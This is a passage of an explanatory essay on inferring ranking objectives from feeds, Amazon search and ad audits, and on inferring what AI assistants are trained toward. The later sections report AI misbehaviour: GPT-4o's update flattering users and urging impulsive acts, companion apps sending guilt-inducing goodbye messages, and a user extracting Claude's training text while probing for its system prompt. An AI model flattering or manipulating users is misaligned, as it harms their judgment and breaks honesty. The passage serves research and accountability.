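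The weights don't fully explain several of the outside findings. Bouchaud and colleagues found that toxic posts drew more than twice as many replies per view as other posts, which fits a high reply weight. But among all posts, ranking cut those with the highest reply rates by 97%. The formula uses a prediction of whether a particular viewer will reply, while a post can have a high reply rate because a few friends are chatting beneath it. Bouchaud and colleagues suggest that Twitter may also retire popular posts to make room for newer discussions. The weights also don't explain why small accounts gained so much or why news links were so rare. Those effects could come from the trained models, the selection of candidate posts or rules applied after scoring.

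### Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 election

Meta allowed academics to run a similar experiment on Facebook and Instagram. Around the 2020 US election, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues moved some consenting users from the ranked feed to a chronological one (*How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, 2023). The change substantially reduced their time and activity on both platforms. These users saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. On Facebook, they also saw less uncivil content and more content from moderate friends. The experiment found no significant effect on political polarization.

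The drop in time spent means ranking kept people on the apps longer than chronological order did. This fits the leaked documents, in which Facebook staff judged ranking changes partly by their effect on usage. It is also consistent with reports that time on Facebook fell after the 2018 "meaningful social interactions" change, because those reports compared the new ranking with an older one. But it doesn't prove that time spent was the goal, because a feed designed only to find news from close friends might also keep people longer than one that buries that news under posts from pages and groups.

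The findings on content are harder to interpret because Facebook was changing its ranking. In 2024 Chhandak Bagchi of the University of Massachusetts Amherst and colleagues objected that Facebook had introduced temporary emergency measures around the election to limit false claims of voter fraud. These measures reduced misinformation in the ranked feed, the experiment's comparison group. Readers could therefore have wrongly concluded that Facebook's normal ranking protects people from untrustworthy sources better than a chronological feed does. Guess and colleagues defended their results as a description of the feeds during the study period, but acknowledged that a different version of the ranking might have produced different results.

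Both positions can be right, because the experiment may have measured the ranking of late 2020 accurately without describing the ranking of 2019 or 2022. Facebook stopped giving weight to angry reactions in about September 2020, which is another reason for caution in applying the results to other years. The objection matters much less for time spent, unless the emergency measures made people stay longer.

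Even if users clearly spend more time on a company's ranked feed than on a chronological one, that is weak evidence that the company is maximizing time spent, because many kinds of ranking could have the same effect. A stricter test is to compare the company's ranking with other rankings. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, over six months around the 2024 US election. They used a browser extension to give 9,386 people either the normal feeds on Facebook, Reddit and X or one of five alternatives, most of which favored posts likely to reduce hostility between political groups.

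On average, the alternatives reduced active use by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, but increased it by 0.32 on X. If X's ranking had already kept desktop users as active as possible, the alternatives could not have increased their use. X may have been optimizing for something else, or optimizing imperfectly for time spent. Some of the alternatives also added posts that X had not chosen, so the increase may not come from reordering alone.

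### Effects and aims

A ranking formula can favor a party without containing any reference to parties. A week after Twitter reported that its ranking favored right-wing politicians, NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics' *Twitter Amplifies Conservative Politicians. Is it Because Users Mock Them?* (2021) proposed an explanation based on how people respond to tweets by members of Congress. The researchers scored each tweet as follows:

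Ratio score = (quotes + replies − retweets) ÷ (quotes + replies + retweets)

A tweet with 30 retweets and a total of 70 quotes and replies scores 0.4. A positive score usually means people are criticizing or mocking the tweet instead of passing it on. Two Democratic senators who had blocked their own party's bills, Kyrsten Sinema and Joe Manchin, had the highest typical scores, and the next 18 members were all Republicans. A system that counts mockery as engagement would amplify such tweets regardless of what its designers thought of the politicians. The researchers stressed that they had not shown this to be the cause.

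The same can happen with emotions. Chavalarias, Bouchaud and Panahi (2023), in *Can Few Lines of Code Change Society?*, simulated a Twitter-like network whose recommender maximized only engagement. It overexposed users to negative content, by up to 300% for some, because the simulated users, like real ones, were drawn to it. Conversely, if a company secretly boosted one party's posts by 20% but those posts drew few reactions, an audit might find no amplification.

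To find out whether predicted reactions explain a political gap, an auditor would need to compare posts with the same predictions. Suppose one party's posts gain 60% from ranking and another's gain 20%. If posts with equal predictions gain 40% whichever party they come from, the predicted reactions account for the gap. If a gap remains, something else in the system favors the first party, such as a filter, a quality score or a deliberate boost. Outsiders can't run this test without the platform's predictions. Public counts of likes and replies are a poor substitute, because posts that ranking promotes collect more of both.

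A remaining gap would still not prove intent, since a spam filter might catch one party's posts more often by accident. Proving intent requires evidence about decisions, such as a rule in the running system that names the favored group, or a record showing that staff kept a change because of whom it helped. Gauthier and colleagues found that X's ranking promoted conservative content and demoted traditional news media in 2023, but their experiment could not show whether anyone at X had chosen those results.

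Internal evidence can also show that a company knowingly tolerated an effect, which is different from wanting it. Bier's statement shows that X knew its reply prediction was spreading angry posts, but not how long X knew before it acted. The 2020 Facebook memo about Zuckerberg's unwillingness to accept a "material tradeoff" goes further, because it records what the company would not give up to reduce the spread of harmful posts.

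## Estimating a ranking formula from its output

Researchers can also treat the order of a list as evidence about the formula that produced it. They collect many ranked lists and measure each item's visible features, such as its age, star rating or number of comments. They then fit a statistical model that predicts which items rank higher, and test it on lists they held back, because a model can do well on the lists it was fitted to by memorizing them. If it predicts the held-back lists well, they look at which features its predictions depend on.

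A simple version compares two items at a time. Each d below is the difference between the items in one feature, and each w is the weight the model gives that difference:

P(first item ranks higher) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˢ), where s = w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + …

Researchers use a computer to find the weights that make the observed rankings most probable. The result resembles a ranking formula, but its weights apply to the quantities the researchers could measure. Feeds mostly rank posts by predictions of how each viewer will respond. Outsiders can't see those predictions, so researchers use public counts instead. A large fitted weight on comment counts could mean that the formula rewards predicted comments, or that it rewards something else that tends to occur alongside comments.

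### What two pairs of posts can reveal

An objective is identifiable if the available observations could single it out from the others that might have produced them. Even under ideal conditions, this takes more than a few observations. Suppose a feed ranks posts by a weighted sum of two predictions, the probability of a like and the probability of a reply, and an outsider somehow knows both for four invented posts:

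| Post | Probability of a like | Probability of a reply | Observed order |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | 0.01 | Above B |
| B | 0.05 | 0.02 | Below A |
| C | 0.05 | 0.03 | Above D |
| D | 0.15 | 0.01 | Below C |

The outsider can recover only the ratio of the two weights, because doubling both would double every score and leave the order unchanged. If a like has a weight of 1 and a reply has a weight of r, the two observed orders imply:

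- A above B: 0.20 + 0.01r > 0.05 + 0.02r, so r < 15
- C above D: 0.05 + 0.03r > 0.15 + 0.01r, so r > 5

The ratio of 10 in X's August 2026 weights fits both orders, but the 2023 ratio of 27 does not. Another pair of posts would narrow the range only if one post had more likes and the other had more replies. If one post has more of both, it ranks first at any positive ratio, and this is probably common because popular posts tend to attract more likes and more replies.

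Ruling out 27 also requires assuming that the formula has no other terms. Suppose post B comes from an account the viewer doesn't follow, and the feed multiplies such posts' scores by 0.75, as X does. At a ratio of 27, A scores 0.47, while B scores 0.59 before the discount and 0.44 after it. A then ranks first, so 27 is still possible. The unseen discount raises the upper limit on the ratio from 15 to 32.5. A small error in the predictions would have a similar effect. If B's true reply probability were 0.015 instead of 0.02, the limit would be 30 even without a discount.

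The outsider may also be wrong to assume that the feed adds its predictions, since engineers at YouTube and Kuaishou have described formulas that multiply them. Multiplying the like probability by the reply probability raised to the power 1.5 also puts A above B and C above D.

Additional pairs can at least expose a wrong assumption. If one pair requires a ratio below 15 and another requires one above 20, no ratio fits both, so the assumed formula is incomplete. The outsider still doesn't know what is missing, which could be a discount, a quality score or a rule about variety.

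### Inverse reinforcement learning

AI researchers study a more general form of this problem, called inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to recover a reward from observed behavior. It reverses reinforcement learning, which finds the behavior that earns the most of a given reward. Researchers usually assume that the observed behavior is the best possible or close to it.

Many rewards can fit the same behavior. A reward of zero for everything makes all behavior equally good, so it fits whatever the program does. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number doesn't change which behavior is best. Other rewards differ only in ways that cancel out over time, so an observer can't tell them apart from the program's behavior.

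Suppose an app chooses videos to earn one point for each minute a user watches. A rival explanation is that it also earns 10 points whenever the user goes from bored to absorbed, and loses 10 whenever the user becomes bored again. If every session starts and ends with the user bored, these extra gains and losses add up to zero. Every possible session therefore has the same total under both rewards, and the same videos are best under both. No number of recorded sessions could show whether the app values absorption.

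The same argument works for any quantity Φ that depends only on the user's current state. If the extra reward at each step is the change in Φ, the extra total is:

(Φ₁ − Φ₀) + (Φ₂ − Φ₁) + … + (Φₙ − Φₙ₋₁) = Φₙ − Φ₀

All the middle terms cancel. If the first and last states are always the same, the extra reward adds the same amount to every session and can't affect which choices are best.

An observer who could change the conditions might be able to tell the two explanations apart. If the app had to stop every session after ten minutes, some users would still be absorbed when it stopped. The rival reward would give those sessions 10 extra points, and the two rewards could then favor different videos.

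The assumption of near-optimal behavior is also doubtful for real feeds, because engineers often guess the ranking weights. If they guess badly, an analyst who treats their feed as optimal will infer a goal that nobody at the company has.

### Amazon's own brands in search results

The Markup's *How We Analyzed Amazon’s Treatment of Its “Brands” in Search Results* (2021) describes an attempt to predict which product Amazon lists first. On 21 January 2021, its journalists ran 11,342 popular searches from Washington, D.C., without logging in. They kept the 3,492 searches whose first page included an Amazon brand or a brand sold only on Amazon. Amazon publishes no complete list of these products, so the journalists assembled their own list of 137,428, which they acknowledged was incomplete. Any that were missing from the list would have been counted as competitors' products, which would probably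 have made any difference between Amazon's products and competitors' look smaller.

Advertisers bought the top spot in 59.7% of these searches. Amazon gave 19.5% of the top spots to its own and exclusive brands, although they filled only 5.8% of the places on the page. Competing brands got 20.8% of the top spots and filled 76.9% of the places.

To find out what best predicted the top spot, the journalists removed the paid listings and compared the first and second remaining products in 1,415 pairs. They used a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees. Each of its 500 trees applied up to three checks to a pair, such as which product had more reviews, and the trees' combined votes predicted which product Amazon had placed first.

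The model had seven features to work with: star ratings, number of reviews, whether the product was among the most clicked for popular searches, whether Amazon sold it, whether Amazon shipped it, whether it was an Amazon or exclusive brand, and a random number. The journalists then removed features one at a time and retrained the model, with these results on pairs it had not seen:

| Features available to the model | Correct predictions |
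|---|---|
| All seven | 73.2% |
| All except Amazon or exclusive brand | 63.5% |
| All except number of reviews | 69.9% |
| All except star ratings | 71.9% |
| All except the random number | 72.3% |
| Amazon or exclusive brand only | 70.7% |

Brand status was clearly the most useful feature. It predicted almost as well by itself as all seven features did together, while the next best feature alone reached 61.5%. Star ratings may have added nothing, since removing them lowered accuracy by 1.3 percentage points and removing a random number lowered it by 0.9. Amazon may still use ratings, because the first two products had already outranked dozens of others, and poorly rated products may have dropped out before the comparison began.

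Amazon did not dispute the data or the analysis. Its spokesperson, Nell Rona, denied that the company favors its store brands in search and said that listings labeled "featured from our brands" were "merchandising placements", not search results. That label appeared on 83.9% of the products from Amazon and exclusive brands in the top spot. The page's source code marked these listings as sponsored, a word shoppers did not see, but also placed them in the grid labeled as search results.

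Amazon might add points for its own brands when it scores products, or it might score all products alike and then insert one of its own at the top. Either method could produce the model's 70.7% accuracy. The positions suggest insertion, because Amazon's brands appeared in the top spot 3.5 times as often as in any other position, and a bonus in the formula would more likely have raised them throughout the page. A shopper sees Amazon's product first in either case, but only the bonus would contradict Amazon's claim about how it scores products.

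The Markup also had no complete data on sales, clicks or returns, and it excluded price because package sizes varied. All of these could affect ranking. Farronato, Fradkin and MacKay (2023), in *Self-Preferencing at Amazon*, included price and many other features. Their browser extension recorded 228,281 results from 3,019 searches by 184 American shoppers in 2022. Within the same search, Amazon's brands appeared an average of 6.16 positions higher than other products. Adjusting for price, reviews, delivery, availability and how well the product's title matched the search reduced the advantage to 3.84 positions. Sponsored products had an advantage of 6.55 positions.

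More than a third of the original gap therefore came from features such as lower prices and more reviews. Farronato and colleagues caution that click and purchase rates, which they couldn't see, might justify the rest. If Amazon ranked products only by the predicted chance of a purchase, and shoppers trusted the Amazon Basics name, those products would rank above rivals with the same price and ratings. The regression would show an advantage for Amazon's brands even though the formula had no term for them. In a later experiment with the same extension, the team found no evidence that Amazon gave its products a distinct advantage in search results.

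Looking only at brands that shoppers don't associate with Amazon could test the trust explanation. In a survey for The Markup, 90% of American adults did not recognize Solimo as an Amazon brand. If Solimo products had the same unexplained advantage as Amazon Basics, trust in Amazon's name could not be the reason, though low prices or strong sales still could be.

### What internal records show about Amazon

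Reuters published evidence from inside Amazon one day before The Markup's investigation. The Wire's *Amazon Copied Products and Rigged Search Results to Promote Its Own Brands*, a republication of the Reuters article, quotes a 2016 strategy document from Amazon's private-brands team in India. According to the document, staff used "search seeding" to put newly launched products among the first two or three search results. They also promoted Solimo with banners above the results.

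Amazon said it could not verify the documents because Reuters had not shared them, and called the claims "factually incorrect and unsubstantiated". One of its lawyers had told Congress in 2019 that its algorithms were "optimized to predict what customers want to buy regardless of the seller". Two of Reuters' sources said seeding also helped products with too few sales for the software to rank. But the document described a plan to get Amazon's own products near the top, which goes beyond giving products with few sales a fair start.

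JT Meng, a former manager who worked on the launch of Amazon's baby wipes, gave a similar account of the United States in The Markup's *Amazon Puts Its Own Brands First Above Better Rated Products* (2021). Meng said that staff copied a competitor's search ranking so that the new Amazon product appeared directly below the competitor's, and kept this up for six months or longer. When they turned it off, Meng said, "Without fail, your product would drop in ranking." This is one person's recollection, but it describes a better test than comparing Amazon's products with rivals' products, because the same product moved after staff changed one thing. Meng also said that Amazon no longer allowed the practice by 2016.

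These accounts show that Amazon could raise its own products in the rankings and, if the Reuters document is accurate, that staff in India did so. They can't confirm what The Markup measured on the American website in 2021, because the document concerned India and, according to Meng, the American practice had ended years earlier. Most of the top listings in The Markup's study also carried a label that neither account mentions.

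The House Judiciary Committee tried to get more recent records from Amazon. In a letter to the US attorney general, the committee (2022) wrote that Amazon's lawyers had denied that the company's algorithms listed Amazon products first, but that Amazon had refused to provide the business records behind this denial. The committee asked the Justice Department to investigate whether Amazon had obstructed Congress. The letter is an accusation, and without the records the committee could not check either Amazon's account or The Markup's.

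The FTC (2023), the US consumer and competition regulator, alleged in an antitrust complaint that Amazon buried search results beneath recommendation panels that favored its private-label products. Parts of the complaint's section on this are redacted. Proof of this allegation would not confirm The Markup's estimate, because the journalists excluded such panels and studied only the main grid of results.

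### Reddit's popular feed

Personalization makes it harder to fit a model, because two people can see different orders for reasons that outsiders can't measure. Chan, Choi and colleagues avoided this problem in *Examining Algorithmic Curation on Social Media* (2025) by studying r/popular, a feed that shows trending Reddit posts in the same order to everyone. They recorded its top 100 posts every two minutes from March 2022 to February 2023, then analyzed a random sample of 10,000 posts.

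One of their models predicted whether a post that had reached the top 50 would be there two minutes later. The figures below are the changes in the odds of staying when one feature doubles and the others stay the same:

| Feature | Change in odds |
|---|---|
| Votes in the last 10 minutes | +161% |
| Total comments | +92% |
| Comments in the last 10 minutes | +19% |
| Share of comments that were toxic or removed | +3% |
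| Age of the post | −39% |
| Score (upvotes minus downvotes) | −48% |

A large change in odds can mean a small change in probability. If a post has a 98% chance of staying, its odds are 49 to 1. Increasing them by 92% gives about 94 to 1, or a 98.9% chance.

Most of the results suit a feed of currently popular posts, but the negative effect of a high score is odd. Taken literally, it means Reddit ranks posts lower for being upvoted. Chan and colleagues suspect that a high score correlates with something missing from their model. For example, suppose two posts of the same age each received 400 votes in the last ten minutes, but one has 20,000 votes in total and the other has 10,000. The post with 20,000 got more of its votes earlier, so it may be losing popularity faster. The negative effect could then reflect that decline, even if the formula rewards a high score.

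The models also left most of the variation unexplained. On a measure of fit where 1 is perfect, those predicting whether a post would stay near the top scored between 0.23 and 0.29. A model predicting whether posts would move up, move down or stay put scored 0.04. A post can fall because a better one arrives, and Chan and colleagues suggest that competition from other posts may be among the missing factors.

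Comments may help a post rise, but a high position also brings more comments. Posts higher in the feed received comments faster, and activity dropped sharply below position 80. This two-way influence also complicates the small positive figure for toxic and removed comments. Chan and colleagues say the figure neither shows that Reddit meant to promote hostile discussions nor rules it out.

Separating cause from effect would require adding votes or comments to randomly chosen posts and comparing them with similar posts left alone. Fishkin's 2014 click experiment on Google was a rough attempt at this kind of intervention.

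### Changing one feature at a time

Advertising gives outsiders more control than ordinary posts do. An advertiser chooses an advertisement's content, budget and intended audience, and the platform then decides which members of that audience see it. If a job advertisement reaches mostly men, the platform may have predicted that men would find it more relevant. But other advertisers may have paid more to reach women, or men may have spent more time on the platform that day. *Having your Privacy Cake and Eating it Too* (Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, 2022) explains that auditors must rule out these alternatives before attributing the difference to the platform's relevance predictions.

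In 2019 Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues held the budget and target audience fixed and varied one feature of the advertisement. As an invented example, suppose competition from other advertisers lowers women's share of the people reached by 10 percentage points. An advertisement for one job reaches an audience that is 40% women, and one for another job, run at the same time, reaches an audience that is 60% women. Neither figure alone shows how the platform treats women, but competition lowered both equally, so it can't explain the 20-point gap. If only the job differs, the platform is responding to the job or to how people react to it.

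The gap could still reflect a difference in how many men and women were qualified for each job. In 2021 Imana and colleagues controlled for this using data on how many men and women already worked at particular companies. They concluded that the delivery of job advertisements was discriminatory, a stronger claim than the earlier finding of bias. Latanya Sweeney had published the first evidence of biased delivery in 2013. The method doesn't transfer easily, because an audit of housing advertisements, or of differences by race, would need other controls.

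These audits show that changing an advertisement's content changes who sees it, but they do not show that anyone at the company asked for a male audience. A model trained only to predict clicks could produce the same result.

Controlled changes are more informative than correlations because they keep the hidden parts of the formula constant. Consider posts A and B again, with a true reply-to-like ratio of 27 and an unseen 0.75 discount on B. The outsider who only observed the order wrongly concluded that the ratio was below 15. Now suppose an auditor can adjust B's predictions and watch for the point at which B draws level with A:

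| Change to post B | Starting value | Value at which B ties with A | Increase needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise only the like probability | 0.05 | 0.0867 | 0.0367 |
| Raise only the reply probability | 0.02 | 0.02136 | 0.00136 |

The increase needed in likes is 27 times the increase needed in replies. The auditor recovers this correct ratio without knowing about the discount, because the discount applies equally to both trials and cancels out. It would not cancel if the auditor compared B with posts that had different discounts, as happens in ordinary feed data. The method still works only if the formula is a weighted sum of its predictions, which the auditor can check by repeating the trials from other starting values. If the ratio changes, the formula is not a simple weighted sum.

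Outsiders can't run this test on a live feed, because they can't set a platform's predictions. Advertisers can change an image or a headline, but one change may affect several predictions. Imana and colleagues propose that platforms give approved auditors limited access to the predictions. An auditor would submit a piece of content and a list of users, and the platform would return relevance scores with random noise added to protect the users' privacy. For an audit of bias in job advertisements, they calculated that the noise would typically require about four times as many users for the same statistical confidence, and never more than 6.34 times. Auditors could then test whether the predictions treat groups differently, but the platform would keep its code, models and weights private, so they wouldn't learn how it combines the predictions into a final order.

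## Finding out what AI assistants are trained toward

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude write answers instead of selecting posts, but the companies that train them combine several scores into one, as platforms do, and don't publish the weights. Outsiders have looked for clues to what this training rewards in the companies' published rules, a text that a user extracted from Claude, OpenAI's explanations of a failed update, and the assistants' behavior.

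### Training by imitation and reward

Training starts with a base model, a neural network that has learned to predict the next word in a huge amount of text. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the next steps for ChatGPT. OpenAI first trains the model to imitate ideal answers written by people or existing models. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers to a prompt, several "reward signals" rate them, and training makes the higher-rated answers more likely. The signals cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows OpenAI's published rules, and whether users like it.

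Some developers get these ratings from a reward model, a second network trained to predict which of two answers people would prefer. Ratings can also come from a program that checks a calculation, or from another AI model that grades answers against written instructions.

An assistant's *training target* is whatever these steps imitate or reward, regardless of how the developer describes it. The four meanings of "objective" in a feed have rough equivalents:

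| In a feed | In an assistant | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction target | What each grader scores | Correctness, or a user's thumbs-up |
| Ranking formula | How training combines the scores into one reward | A weighted sum |
| Launch metric | Which measurements decide a release | Ratings in a trial with some users |
| Business goal | What the company wants from the product | More users or revenue |

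Suppose someone shows an assistant a weak business plan, and training combines two scores:

Reward = main grader's score + w × predicted chance of a thumbs-up

| Answer | Main grader's score | Chance of a thumbs-up | Reward if w = 0.3 | Reward if w = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.95 | 1.15 |
| Flattering | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.87 | 1.23 |

The two answers tie at a weight of 0.5. Above that, training makes flattery more common, although the main grader still scores the candid answer higher and nobody at the company asked for flattery. As with the feed, an outsider who sees the flattery can't work out the weight without knowing the scores.

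The comparison with a feed is weaker after training. Changing a ranking weight alters a feed at once, but an assistant doesn't use the reward formula when it answers a user. Training has already changed the numbers inside the network, and the finished network contains neither the graders nor their weights.

The model may also have learned something other than what the graders were meant to reward. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) acknowledges that a model can give the right answers in training for unintended reasons and behave in unintended ways in new situations. For example, if graders reward correct answers and the users in the training conversations are nearly always right, the model could learn to agree with users. The mistake would show only when a user was wrong.

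Companies can also change an assistant's behavior without training, by editing the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation. Chan's *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* reports that an unauthorized edit in July 2025 led Grok to make frequent antisemitic comments. Someone who saw only the comments might have blamed a recent change in training.

### Published rules as evidence

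In January 2026, Anthropic, which makes Claude, published a long description of the values and behavior it wants from the model. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) says that it plays a crucial role in training and directly shapes Claude's behavior. Several Claude models are among the credited authors.

OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, first appeared in 2024. The revision of 29 October 2026 organizes it around five values, which *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) lists as faithfulness to human intent, minimizing harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI says in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that it made the change because more capable models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover.

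The Model Spec is weaker evidence about training than it may look. OpenAI calls it "an interface, not an implementation", writes it mainly for people to read, and usually aims to describe behavior up to three months ahead of the present. It leaves out the training methods. The company also gives four reasons why its models depart from the text:

- Training can lag behind changes to the rules.
- Training can accidentally teach behavior that breaks them.
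- Training can't cover every situation.
- Models can generalize in ways nobody intended.

Constantin reports that OpenAI made a similar admission about the October revision and was testing new ways to teach its values.

OpenAI has measured how closely its models follow its rules. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) tested six models on 596 short conversations. In one, a business has set up an assistant that may answer only with a single haiku, and a user asks for three. The answer complies with the rules if it contains only one. An AI grader scored each answer from 1 to 7, and only a 6 or 7 counted as compliant. The share of compliant answers rose from 72% for GPT-4o, a 2024 model, to 89% for GPT-5 Thinking, a 2025 model. Two later models scored 84% and 87%.

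The grader was GPT-5 Thinking, so the model with the highest score graded its own answers. Researchers did check the grading instructions against sample answers that people had labeled, which makes gross errors less likely. Guo and Wolfe caution against relying on the absolute scores, because the test doesn't weight rules by their importance or by how often they come up. Some of the improvement was to be expected, since OpenAI changed the rules after it trained the older models.

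Even a perfect score would describe only how a model behaves. A model might give honest answers because a grader checked them against the honesty rule, or because the people who compared answers preferred honest ones. Chan, of the research organization GovAI, therefore distinguishes evidence about a model's behavior from evidence about the process that produced it, and proposes that developers publish both. They could explain, for instance, how their rules influence the creation of training data. He expects the most informative details to be too commercially sensitive to publish, and outsiders would struggle to verify what developers did publish. He also points out that a company that had trained a model to be secretly loyal to someone probably wouldn't mention this in its public rules, so a model's compliance with those rules can't exclude a secret loyalty.

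Changes in wording reveal even less about training. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) lists "misaligned goals", where the assistant pursues the wrong objective, as a separate category of risk. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) found that the new version merges this category with execution errors, under failures that originate with the model. OpenAI may have changed its view of the risk or just simplified its headings, but neither would show that it had changed a grader.

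### The text drawn out of Claude

Before Anthropic published Claude's constitution, a user found part of the text it had trained Claude on. On the day Claude Opus 4.5 was released in late November 2025, Richard Weiss was trying to get the model to reveal its system prompt. Some of its answers included a section labeled "soul_overview". *Claude 4.5 Opus' Soul Document* (Willison, 2025) quotes Weiss explaining that language models often invent such sections. But when Weiss regenerated the answer ten times, the only difference was one missing parenthetical remark. He eventually recovered about 14,000 tokens of text on Claude's character and ethics.

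Near-identical copies are good evidence that the model was recalling something stable, because newly invented text would normally vary. But a model can repeat the same mistake every time, so the copies don't show that the recollection was accurate or that the text came from Anthropic. An earlier model, Claude Opus 4, could not reproduce the document, which suggests that the text wasn't just what any Claude model would write when asked about its values.

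Willison waited for Anthropic to confirm the find before reporting it. Amanda Askell, an ethicist at the company according to The Decoder's *Leaked "Soul Doc" reveals how Anthropic programs Claude’s character*, wrote that the text was based on a real document and that "we did train Claude on it". She said the training included supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples. She added that the extracted versions were not always completely accurate, but that most were "pretty faithful".

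The extraction therefore revealed training material, which no one has managed with a feed. It also supports Anthropic's later statement about the constitution, at least for an earlier draft. But it reveals little about reinforcement learning. Graders may have scored answers against every line of the document, a few lines, or none, and other rewards may have had more influence.

The exact wording also remains uncertain. *Claude's new constitution* (Willison, 2026) reports that the official constitution is over 35,000 tokens long, which makes it more than twice as long as the extracted text. Readers who compared the two noticed that the extracted text repeatedly mentions revenue in passages that have no counterpart in the official version. Anthropic was still revising the document when Weiss found it, so the company may have removed those mentions, or later training may have distorted the model's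 memory of the original. The difference matters to anyone citing those passages as evidence of a business goal, but outsiders can't tell which happened without the draft that Anthropic used.

### The flattering update to GPT-4o

The clearest evidence of what an AI assistant is rewarded for comes from a company's own account of a mistake. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. The update made the model flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse. Two days later OpenAI edited the system prompt to limit the damage, then withdrew the update.

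In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published that month, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. Its second, on 2 May, was more specific. OpenAI wrote that the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, this had weakened the primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". In the business plan example, the weight on thumbs-up ratings had become too large relative to the main grader's score.

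This account identifies a signal and the direction of its effect, and OpenAI had little reason to invent a fault in its own training. But the account doesn't give the weights or explain what the primary signal measured, and OpenAI called its conclusion an early assessment. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and OpenAI didn't report retraining the model without the thumbs signal to see whether the flattery disappeared. Facebook's data scientists had similar trouble isolating the effect of one change when the company stopped counting angry reactions and changed other weights in the same round.

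In its April explanation, OpenAI described thumbs ratings as something it already used to teach its models, but in May it presented the signal as new. Both could be true if the company had previously used the ratings in another way, such as to choose examples for its models to imitate, but it didn't explain this in either account.

The May account is unusually informative about the launch metric. Results looked good both on standard sets of questions and in a trial with a small number of users, which tracked thumbs ratings, choices between pairs of answers, and patterns of use. Some expert testers had said the model felt "slightly off", but no test measured flattery, and OpenAI launched the update because the trial users liked it. The trial was poorly suited to catching flattery because it relied partly on the same kind of approval that training had just begun to reward.

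In November 2025 employees told the New York Times that people in the trial were more likely to come back to the new version each day, and that this helped outweigh the testers' doubts. If so, return visits influenced the release. Training may not have rewarded those visits, because a version that learned to please people could bring them back without any grader measuring whether they returned. Over many releases the distinction matters less, because a company that trains several candidates and keeps the one people return to most will gradually select for return visits, just as launch experiments shape a feed.

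The Times also reported on an internal memo from October 2025 that set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. In its summary of the Model Spec, OpenAI publicly commits to optimizing answers for users' benefit and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". The memo doesn't show that the company broke this promise, because new features or advertising could also bring in users, and OpenAI gets to decide which time counts as "non-beneficial". To test the promise, an outsider would need to know what the graders scored and how staff chose between candidate models.

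The GPT-4o case also shows that published rules can be misleading evidence about training. The Model Spec in force at the time explicitly discouraged sycophancy, so a careful reader would have concluded that training did too. OpenAI probably intended that, but the combined reward had the opposite effect. The October 2026 version includes a warning, quoted by Mowshowitz, against a model that "optimizes for immediate approval". Readers can't tell from the warning whether thumbs ratings are still part of the reward. In April 2025, OpenAI had promised to give heavy weight to "long-term user satisfaction" instead. If it measures that by whether people keep coming back, the new signal would resemble the retention metrics behind many feeds.

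### Tests for flattery and prolonged conversations

Researchers had measured flattery in assistants before the GPT-4o update. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues, many of them at Anthropic, asked five assistants to comment on arguments that the user sometimes claimed to like and sometimes claimed to dislike. The assistants were more positive about the same argument when the user claimed to like it. The comparison shows that the user's stated opinion affected the answers, but it doesn't show why.

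The researchers then looked at a possible cause, using records of people choosing between two answers. Other things being equal, people were more likely to choose the answer that matched the user's views. Developers train reward models on such choices, so a reward model could learn to favor agreement. But some flattery was present before reinforcement learning began, so rewards can't be the whole explanation. The researchers could draw these conclusions about training only because they examined more than the assistants' answers.

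*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that 11 AI models endorsed what users had done about 50% more often than people did. Participants rated the flattering answers as better and were more willing to use the flattering model again. Rewarding a model for high ratings or for return visits could therefore produce flattery, as could training it to imitate agreeable examples. This suggests why a model's answers alone are not enough to identify what it was trained toward.

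The same ambiguity affects tests of whether chatbots try to prolong conversations. For *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), De Freitas and colleagues had a language model play users of popular companion apps, which offer friendship or romance, and say goodbye. In more than a third of cases the app replied with a manipulative message, such as one that would make a user feel guilty for leaving. The same reply could result from training that rewarded longer sessions, a system prompt that called for clinginess, or a habit the model picked up from fiction, where characters often plead with someone not to go.

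Conversations from real users show how often such behavior occurs outside a test, but they are harder to interpret. In November 2025 the Washington Post analyzed 47,000 ChatGPT conversations that users had made public through shared links. ChatGPT began its replies with words like "yes" or "correct" almost ten times as often as with words like "no" or "wrong". This ratio alone doesn't establish flattery, because if users were right nine times out of ten, a candid assistant would agree with them nine times as often as it disagreed. The conversations also may not be representative, since users chose which ones to share.

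For *WildChat* (2024), Zhao, Ren and colleagues offered people free access to OpenAI's models in return for permission to record their conversations, and collected about a million. This avoids the bias that arises when people choose which conversations to share. But the users reached the models through the researchers' website rather than ChatGPT, so the records may miss the effects of ChatGPT's system prompt and its memory of earlier chats.

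Donated ChatGPT histories would be most useful if they covered a known change. Researchers could compare the same people's conversations before and after the 25 April 2025 update and measure how much more ChatGPT flattered them. They would need to analyze the days before and after OpenAI edited the system prompt separately. A clear jump on the release date would suggest only that the update as a whole increased flattery, not that the thumbs signal within it did.

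### How an audit of restaurant recommendations went wrong

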